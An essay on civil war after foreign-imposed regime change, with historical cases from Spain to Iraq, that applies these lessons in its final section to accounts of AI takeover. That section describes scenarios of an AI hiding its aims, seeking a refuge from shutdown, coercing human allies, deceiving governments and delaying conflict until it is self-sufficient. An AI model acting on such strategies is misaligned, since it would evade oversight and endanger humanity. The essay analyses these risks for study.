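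Peic and Reiter found that changing a country's institutions was almost a precondition for civil war, but in Downes's data the risk was highest where the foreign power changed only the leader. The studies cover different periods and use different definitions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Changing institutions could also have opposite effects in different places, since one occupier may abolish an army and leave nothing in its place, while another may stay for years and train a new police force.

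The measured rate of civil war also depends on how many years after a regime change are counted. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from an essay that Downes published in 2011, says that more than 40 percent of the affected states had a civil war within ten years. One of its examples is Guatemala, where the United States helped to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz in 1954. The leaders it supported reversed his land reform and alienated many army officers, and a rebellion began in November 1960, six years after the coup. Downes's ten-year count includes this war, but Peic and Reiter's five-year count would not. Wars that start this late may be one reason defeat in war looks so important in Peic and Reiter's study.

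The defeated side recovered in some of these civil wars but not others. In Cambodia, Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in early 1979, but their leaders and many fighters escaped to the Thai border and fought the new government for a decade. In Hungary, a Romanian invasion removed the communist government in 1919, and much of the violence that followed came from the new rulers, who killed roughly 5,000 supposed communists and sympathisers. A count that includes cases like Hungary overstates how often defeated forces recover.

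Other definitions of civil war leave out some resistance to foreign occupation. As a check on their results, Peic and Reiter added 15 countries that were under foreign occupation at some point between 1937 and 1945. They recorded the start of only one civil war in 60 country-years, in Yugoslavia in 1942, even though Poles, Greeks and Ethiopians also fought their occupiers in that period. A war against a foreign army does not always count as a civil war, so insurgencies may be more common than these figures suggest.

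### Do invaders choose fragile countries?

Countries where foreign powers overthrow the government may have been likely to have civil wars anyway. Downes and Jonathan Monten observe in a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to imposed regime change. Poor states with weak police and armies also have more civil wars, whether or not a foreign power invades them.

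This alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that 40 of the world's 200 states are fragile, each with a 30 percent chance of civil war in a decade, and that the other 160 each have a 6 percent chance. Foreign powers then remove 16 governments in fragile states and four in stable ones. Even if the removals have no effect, about 25 percent of the targeted states will have a civil war, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Someone who compared only these rates would conclude that regime change nearly triples the risk.

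Both studies try to avoid this by comparing countries that are alike in wealth and other respects. But researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and an invader may know of weaknesses in a government that do not appear in any data set. Selection can also work in the other direction, because governments sometimes decide against an invasion when they expect a long insurgency. The countries they do invade may therefore seem less prone to insurgency than average.

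Adjusting for the wrong variables can also distort the estimate. In a review of *Catastrophic Success*, James Lee Ray writes that Downes should have been more selective about his control variables and left out any that lie between the regime change and its result. If an invasion ruins an economy and the poverty then leads to civil war, comparing the country only with others that are equally poor misses part of the invasion's effect. Researchers should adjust for the country's wealth before the invasion instead.

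A related study, *Forced to Be Free* (Monten and Downes, 2013), examined whether democracy followed 70 regime changes in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections and other reforms seldom led to democracy unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. William Nomikos challenged the study in *Correspondence* (Nomikos, Downes and Monten, 2013), and his replication data reclassify some of its cases as attempts to impose democracy. With only 70 cases, reclassifying a few can change the result.

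A country can fail to become a democracy without having a civil war, so this study does not measure the risk of civil war. But it gives a reason not to credit the occupiers alone for democracy in Germany and Japan, both industrial countries that had held contested elections before their dictatorships.

### Germany, Japan and Panama

Germany in 1945 was at high risk of civil war, according to the statistical findings. It had lost a war between states, and its conquerors abolished the government and dissolved the army. The Nazis had also prepared for guerrilla war, which Saddam's government apparently had not. From late 1944 the SS trained men for an organisation called Werwolf, and in March 1945 one of its teams killed the American-appointed mayor of Aachen. Some sabotage and murders continued after the surrender, but no insurgency developed.

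Germany had few men available to fight. About five million German servicemen had died in the war, and the Allies held most of the survivors as prisoners, many for months or years. Germans who wanted to keep fighting had no sanctuary, because Allied armies occupied the whole country and no neighbour would shelter them. The high command had signed a surrender covering all German forces, and many Germans in the west regarded the Americans and British as protection against the Soviet Union.

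Japan had millions of trained soldiers at home or soon to return from overseas, but their emperor told them to stop fighting. Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, and members of his family flew to army headquarters abroad to make sure that commanders complied. One lieutenant, Hiroo Onoda, did not believe that the war was over and held out in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. The Americans let Hirohito keep his throne and worked through the existing Japanese government, which disbanded its own army. Japan was never without a working state, even as it adopted a new constitution in 1947, written largely by American officials. The commitment problem was therefore much less severe than in Afghanistan, since Japan kept its emperor and ministries and could see the victor honouring the bargain.

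American troops invaded Panama on 20 December 1989, and the country's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered two weeks later. The United States had about 27,000 troops in a country of 2.4 million people, and many of those troops were in bases it had occupied for decades. The new president, Guillermo Endara, had won the May 1989 election, which Noriega had annulled, so he had a claim to office independent of the invasion.

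Endara's government turned Noriega's forces into a police service and kept most of the men. Panama therefore had few unemployed soldiers for an insurgency to recruit, unlike Iraq after Bremer's order. But keeping the men was risky, and in December 1990 a former police chief seized the police headquarters with about a hundred men. American troops had to end the mutiny. Noriega also had no sanctuary to wait in and no neighbour ready to arm his followers, so we can't tell from Panama how much keeping the soldiers employed helped to prevent an insurgency.

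### Mexico and Spain, invaded twice

The American war with Mexico is a useful comparison because Mexico tried to fight a guerrilla war. In April 1847 its government authorised 72 men, 21 of them serving officers, to raise irregular units and attack American convoys, according to Carney's *The Occupation of Mexico*. The United States never had more than 30,000 troops in a country of seven million, or about 4 per 1,000 inhabitants. Its army took Mexico City in September 1847, and the war ended in 1848 without the long resistance seen in Spain.

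In *The Dawn of Guerrilla Warfare*, the historian Benjamin Swenson credits Winfield Scott, the American commander in central Mexico. Scott had studied Napoleon's failure in Spain and used his copy of William Napier's history of the Peninsular War to plan his campaign. According to StrategyPage's review of the book, Swenson argues that the French had provoked the Spanish by trying to overthrow their state, showing contempt for their religion and responding brutally to resistance. Scott tried to avoid these mistakes by prosecuting soldiers for crimes against civilians, paying for supplies and protecting churches.

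Events in northern Mexico partly support Swenson. General Zachary Taylor's regular troops were fairly popular in Matamoros until American volunteers arrived in the summer of 1846. The volunteers robbed farms and committed some twenty murders in their first month. Taylor did little to stop them, and guerrilla bands began to form. In February 1847 horsemen attacked a train of 110 wagons near the village of Ramos and killed about fifty of its drivers.

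The Americans combined good conduct with punishment and force. In the north they fined whole communities for guerrilla attacks. Attacks there had fallen considerably by the end of 1847. General John Wool, Taylor's successor, credited the fines and locally recruited police, while others gave more credit to patrols and larger convoy guards. Scott also used the Texas Rangers, who were notorious for abusing civilians, against guerrillas around the road to Mexico City, as Jennings's *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes.

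The Americans' aims probably mattered more than their conduct. They wanted to take Mexico's thinly populated northern lands and go home, so they needed a Mexican government that could sign a treaty. One did so in February 1848, giving up the territory for $15 million, as *War on the Rocks* recounts. It had reasons to settle besides the loss of its capital, since the Mexican elite were more worried about rebels at home than about the invaders, according to *Small Wars Journal*. The cause missing in Mexico was an imposed ruler whom people could fight to remove, so the American war was not strictly a regime change.

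French troops took Mexico City in June 1863, and Napoleon III installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor of Mexico. President Benito Juárez retreated towards the American border, and his supporters kept fighting, often as guerrillas. The last French troops left in early 1867, and Juárez's forces captured Maximilian and shot him that June.

Spain shows the same difference in the opposite order. In 1808 the French deposed Ferdinand VII. In 1823 another French army invaded, this time to free him from a liberal government and restore his full powers. It reached Madrid in less than seven weeks and met little guerrilla resistance. Many of the rural clergy who had preached against Napoleon's troops welcomed this army. Espoz y Mina, who now fought for the liberals in Catalonia, could not start another popular war. Civil war broke out ten years later, but it was over who should succeed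 Ferdinand.

In both Spain and Mexico, the long guerrilla war followed the attempt to install an outsider, which fits Downes's finding about new and restored rulers. Comparing cases within the same country removes some of the differences between states that make the statistics hard to interpret, but other conditions still varied. The French army of 1823 paid for much of its food, and by 1865 the United States was pressing France to leave Mexico.

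### What the base rate supports

If we know only that a foreign power has removed a government, Downes's older count suggests roughly a 40 percent chance of civil war within ten years. This is high, though most such countries avoided one. The figure averages very different events, from coups with foreign backing to the conquest of whole countries, so the estimate should change as we learn more about a particular case.

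Suppose that armies scattered twice as often in the regime changes that led to civil war as in those that did not. Learning that an army had scattered would then raise the estimated chance of civil war from 40 to 57 percent. If old rulers were restored half as often in the cases that led to war, learning of a restoration would lower the estimate from 40 to 25 percent. These ratios are invented, and the published estimates are too uncertain to supply exact ones, but both the statistics and the cases support the direction of each change.

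Afghanistan and Iraq had most of the warning signs: defeat in war, a scattered army and new rulers who owed their positions to foreign support. An informed observer in 2001 or 2003 should therefore have put the chance of civil war at about even or somewhat higher. The figures are much less useful for predicting what happens once such a war begins, because a war the rebels lose within two years counts the same as one in which they retake the capital after twenty.

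## What the record implies for accounts of AI takeover

The occupiers of Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq needed food, wages and local officials, and their governments could order them home. An AI system that took control from humanity might face some of these constraints but not others, so the three wars are evidence about an AI takeover only where the same mechanisms would operate.

Many accounts of AI takeover involve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report judged that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to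 real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### What the accounts expect after the first blow

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AIs might want to do this, and argues that enough of them could do it without being cleverer than people.

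Suppose it takes 10^30 calculations to train an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, and 10^14 calculations a second to run one copy. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

This is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies running for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

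Karnofsky grants that these AIs would start out vulnerable, because people could shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He expects them to behave well while they look for a "headquarters" safe from shutdown, perhaps on property held for them by human allies, whom they might recruit with promises, money or threats. He compares the AIs to a population that doesn't attack its government until it sees a chance to win. This makes the AIs the insurgents and humanity the government. Karnofsky says little about what people would do after losing.

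*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast, presented as one of many possible futures, that covers the aftermath in more detail. In the worse of its two endings, a company's AI decides against an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still "pull the plug". It makes itself a trusted adviser to the American government instead. In 2028 it directs human workers in building robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. By 2029 hardly any work requires a person. Kokotajlo and colleagues think most people would not resist even then, because the AI has such a hold on political institutions. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

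Napoleon and Bush removed governments first and then looked for people to cooperate with them. The AI in this scenario gets people's cooperation first and turns to violence only once it no longer needs them. A defeated population therefore never regroups while the AI still depends on it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a war with superintelligent AI would be one-sided, like a chess game between a modern program and the best human players. Their chapter on the subject is titled "We'd Lose", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*. A reviewer for Lawfare thinks they leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Chess is a reasonable comparison for the gap in skill, but it is misleading about how wars end. Losing the king ends a chess game, but Spain fought for six years despite losing its king in the first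 weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a strong enough opponent would foresee this and not rely on anyone's surrender.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, expects "pockets of human resistance" to lose, perhaps without realising that the war is over. In what he calls "phantasmal war", the AI would attack people's shared sense of what is real, so that soldiers never left their barracks. His earlier article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), describes the kind of ruler he has in mind, a "singleton", which is Bostrom's word for a single authority at the highest level of human organisation.

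Zweibelson's own fiction suggests a limit to such a war. In one scenario, 80 percent of Taiwan's people suddenly stop wanting to resist China. The other 20 percent seem to be people who rarely use computers or certain social media. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so more than four million would still be willing to resist. In Iraq, 1,000 recruits a month amounted to one person in 25,000. Mass persuasion would have to work on nearly everybody before an insurgency ran short of recruits, though four million isolated people might never find each other.

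Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, is more sceptical about extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he describes a 2025 study in which his team examined three kinds of catastrophe that an AI might cause. The team concluded that one of them would probably leave survivors but could not rule out extinction from the other two. Because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep going without people once society collapsed. Some forecasters share this scepticism. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament, who said perhaps the most common argument there against extinction was that killing close to all humans is "incredibly difficult".

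The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It points out that the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. That is one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, but the ratio leaves out the soldiers who had already died in five days of fighting. It also reflects only what it took to force a surrender. Some Dutch people kept resisting in secret, and the country regained its freedom when Allied armies arrived.

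Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq barely feature in these arguments. Karnofsky writes about civil wars in general, Zweibelson mostly about theories of war, and the Observatory about the Netherlands. Their accounts allow a comparison with the three wars but largely don't make it.

### Survival, resistance and recovery

Vermeer and the Observatory disagree less than they seem, because they address different outcomes. Survival means some people remain alive. Resistance means organised groups keep fighting or obstructing the conqueror, and recovery means people regain control over their future. Most people survived the three wars, and resistance lasted for years in each. The old rulers regained power in Afghanistan and, with the help of a large foreign army, in Spain, but not in Iraq.

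Survivors of an AI attack may be too few and too scattered to resist. Vermeer calculates that something deadly to 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But 800,000 survivors would average one person for roughly every 170 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. Espoz y Mina's 9,000 men depended on villages for food, customs posts for money and spies for warnings. Scattered survivors would have none of this support, and many would spend all their time finding food.

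People could also survive and lose control without resisting. One expert suggests, in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*, that humans might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. The three wars are poor evidence about this possibility because people in all three countries could see that foreigners had removed their government.

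### The case for a long resistance

The best reason to expect an insurgency is that an AI might still need human workers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one with the chips, power supply and robots to keep copying itself if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But takeover could come earlier, since Cotra thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while relying on people for important physical work.

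Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with her, the journalist Timothy B. Lee stresses how scattered these people's jobs are. If a factory needs material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Workers also know much that nobody has written down. Lee thinks if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

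An AI in this position would have the same problem as an occupier, because it would have to keep mines, power lines and chip plants running in thousands of places while its opponents could choose where to obstruct it. The French had this problem in Spain, where eventually only about 60,000 of their 300,000 men were free to face the allied armies. If the AI needed 20 million workers and one in a thousand turned to sabotage, there would be 20,000 saboteurs, about as many people as American officials estimated were in the whole Iraqi insurgency in October 2004. The saboteurs would already be inside the places the AI needed, and many other workers could stop work. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* makes a similar point about human rulers, whose institutions fail if enough people leave them.

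Robots can already do some of these jobs. Manufacturers are making humanoid robots by the thousand, but in the conversation with Lee, Cotra concedes that these are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their control software, which could improve quickly. Lee is more concerned about the hardware, especially the hands, reliability and repair costs. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs with simpler robots and to hire people for the rest.

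That remainder could keep many people necessary. A robot that handles 1,000 parts a day and succeeds with 96 percent of them fails 40 times a day, and somebody has to deal with each failure. If a job has ten steps and the robot has a 90 percent chance of completing each one, it will finish the job only about 35 percent of the time. People who wanted to obstruct the machines could make them fail more often. But if Cotra is right that software is the main problem, AI may not need people to do physical work for long.

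Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They agree that a weaker stage would come first, in which an AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that.

The number of workers an AI needs affects how hard they would be to control. At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 guards for every 1,000 people, an AI would need 400,000 guards for 20 million workers but only 100 for 5,000. Cotra says that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a few coerced people or willing defectors could become important in a takeover. Controlling 5,000 people in a few compounds would be more like running a prison than occupying a country, so the three wars provide little evidence about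 how hard it would be.

### The case for a short one

Many of the reasons occupiers lost might not apply to an AI. The Americans could leave Afghanistan and be safe at home, so they would keep fighting only if the war seemed worth it. They also accepted some limits on violence, and Pakistan gave their enemies refuge. An AI might have no home to withdraw to and no voters to answer to, and it might regard control as necessary to its own survival. Fisher observes that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians and that fully automated forces would remove this restraint.

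An AI might not need a governed population either. Suchet wanted taxes and supplies from the people of Aragon, and the Americans wanted Iraqis to run a state, so both needed cooperation that people could withhold. A self-sufficient AI that wanted land, minerals and energy could keep people away from these resources and let them live or die elsewhere. It would not need their labour or taxes, so refusing to provide them would not hinder it.

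The record also includes conquests that did not lead to insurgency. Germany and Japan had millions of trained men in 1945, yet few of them took up arms against the occupiers. If an AI could defeat every state as thoroughly as the Allies defeated Germany, Spain might be the wrong precedent.

This case is strong but gives too much weight to restraint. Napoleon had no voters to satisfy, and his troops shot hostages and burned villages. At their peak they numbered about 31 for every 1,000 Spaniards. They still lost, largely because they also had to fight Wellington and because Napoleon took men away for Russia. By Downes's account, mass violence works against a small population that gets no outside help and lives in a limited territory. After a worldwide takeover there might be no refuge, but the population would be about eight billion and the territory the whole planet. An AI would need enormous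 forces to overcome those two differences.

The argument that an AI could do without people's consent is harder to answer. Every occupier in the three wars needed some of the inhabitants, if only as informers, so none of these wars shows how people might resist a conqueror that needed nobody.

### Which causes of regeneration would remain

The table separates an AI that still depends on millions of workers from one that could sustain itself. Each entry is a judgement based on the three wars and assumes that people realise they have lost control.

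| Cause of regeneration | AI that depends on millions of workers | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving fighters and arms | Holds | Holds unless the AI kills nearly everyone |
| Lack of credible terms | Weakens while the AI needs workers | Holds, and probably grows stronger |
| Local networks | Hold locally, weaken between regions | Weaken, and vanish if few people survive |
| Replaceable leaders | Holds | Weakens if the AI can find new leaders quickly |
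| Hidden identity | Weakens | Vanishes if the AI has no reason to spare anyone |
| Outside help | Vanishes unless a rival state or AI remains free | The same |
| Occupier's limited troops and will | Troops stay limited, will is uncertain | Mostly vanishes once there are enough robots |

Fighters and weapons would be plentiful after any takeover that left most people alive. The Small Arms Survey, a Swiss research group, estimated in 2018 that civilians owned about 857 million firearms. Karnofsky expects AIs to be able to disable or take over much of the world's military equipment, but rifles would still work. How useful they would be is less clear. The Taliban could hurt the Americans by killing soldiers, whereas an AI might lose only a machine it could replace and a copy of itself it could restore.

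People would find it hard to trust an AI's surrender terms, because they could not inspect its goals and nobody would be strong enough to enforce its promises. While the AI needed workers it would have a reason to treat them well, but every new robot factory would weaken that reason. Suppose a worker judges his prospects as the commander in the earlier example did, so that submission is worth 30*p* − 20, where *p* is his chance of safety, and fighting is worth −5. He puts *p* at 0.9 while the AI needs him and at 0.3 afterwards, which makes submission worth 7 in the first period and −11 in the second. If he gives both periods equal weight, the average is −2, so he submits now. By the time he would rather fight, the AI no longer needs him and fighting may be far more dangerous than it was. People who distrust the AI may therefore still not resist it during the period when resistance could do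 the most damage.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how AIs could get round the commitment problem with each other. The American and Chinese systems jointly design a successor that will carry out their bargain, and each side watches as it replaces the old systems. The human governments think the successor will serve them too, but only the AIs understand what they have built. If such a deception succeeded, the lack of credible terms would not cause an insurgency, because people would believe they had good terms.

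Local ties would probably survive an AI's control of communications. Guerrilla leaders in Navarre had no telephones and found recruits and informers through priests, relatives and neighbours. Links between regions would be much more vulnerable. In Pakistan's tribal areas, fear of drones made militants stop using phones and avoid meeting in groups. Bands cut off from each other might last for years, as some of Spain's did, but they would struggle to combine for large operations.

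Most armed groups survive the loss of a leader, but an AI might be able to remove leaders much more often than any government has. Price's formula allows a rough estimate of the effect. If new groups would otherwise have a 3 percent chance of ending each year, about 86 percent would last five years. If each lost its leader every year, only about 27 percent would. The formula is based on ordinary terrorist groups, and this estimate extends it well beyond that data. The estimate also leaves out any new groups that replace the old ones, which could keep forming for as long as the population supplied recruits.

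Better technology might make the most difference by identifying fighters who hide among civilians. In the earlier example of a town with 100 fighters among 10,000 people, the soldiers caught 90 fighters and 495 innocent people. With a system that found the same 90 fighters but misidentified only 0.1 percent of everyone else, they would arrest about ten innocent people. No system that accurate has appeared in a real war. Israel had exceptional surveillance in Gaza and still struggled to identify fighters. In Afghanistan, according to UnHerd, the American AI system Raven Sentry apparently helped to stop several attacks, but the programme ended as the government collapsed.

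A conqueror also faces the identification problem only if it wants to spare somebody. Indiscriminate violence tends to backfire because people see that obedience will not protect them. This would matter to an AI only if it needed people's obedience, for example because it depended on their work.

Outside help did more than anything else to turn resistance into recovery in Spain, and a takeover of the whole world would leave nobody to provide it. People disagree about whether any takeover would be that complete. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives only one side powerful AI, and thinks its ending would be far from certain if people had such tools for their own defence. Karnofsky's answer to such arguments is that a balance of power among companies and governments does not help if their AIs cooperate against humans. The American and Chinese systems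 do this in *AI 2027*. If some AIs stayed loyal, or if hostile ones fought each other, people might have an ally like Wellington's army, but they might also end up ruled by whichever AI won.

A shortage of troops might last longer than any lack of will. If the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 people applied to eight billion people and one robot could replace one soldier, an AI would need 160 million robots. If factories made 10,000 humanoids in the first year, a rate Cotra mentions for present production, and doubled their output every year, they would need 14 years to make that many. If they started at the million a month in *AI 2027*, with the same doubling, they would need less than four. These figures are only illustrative, because the rule is unreliable even for human armies and a network of cameras might replace many patrols. But the difference between them shows how much depends on the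 industry an AI already controls when it acts.

The Spanish fought for six years and the Taliban for nearly twenty. If robot production grew quickly, an AI could stop depending on human workers in less time than either, and a human resistance would then lose its main leverage. The resistance would have its best chance of recovering control before that, while strikes and sabotage could still slow the building of robots. An AI able to plan a takeover could presumably work this out, and would have good reason to delay open conflict until it no longer needed people.
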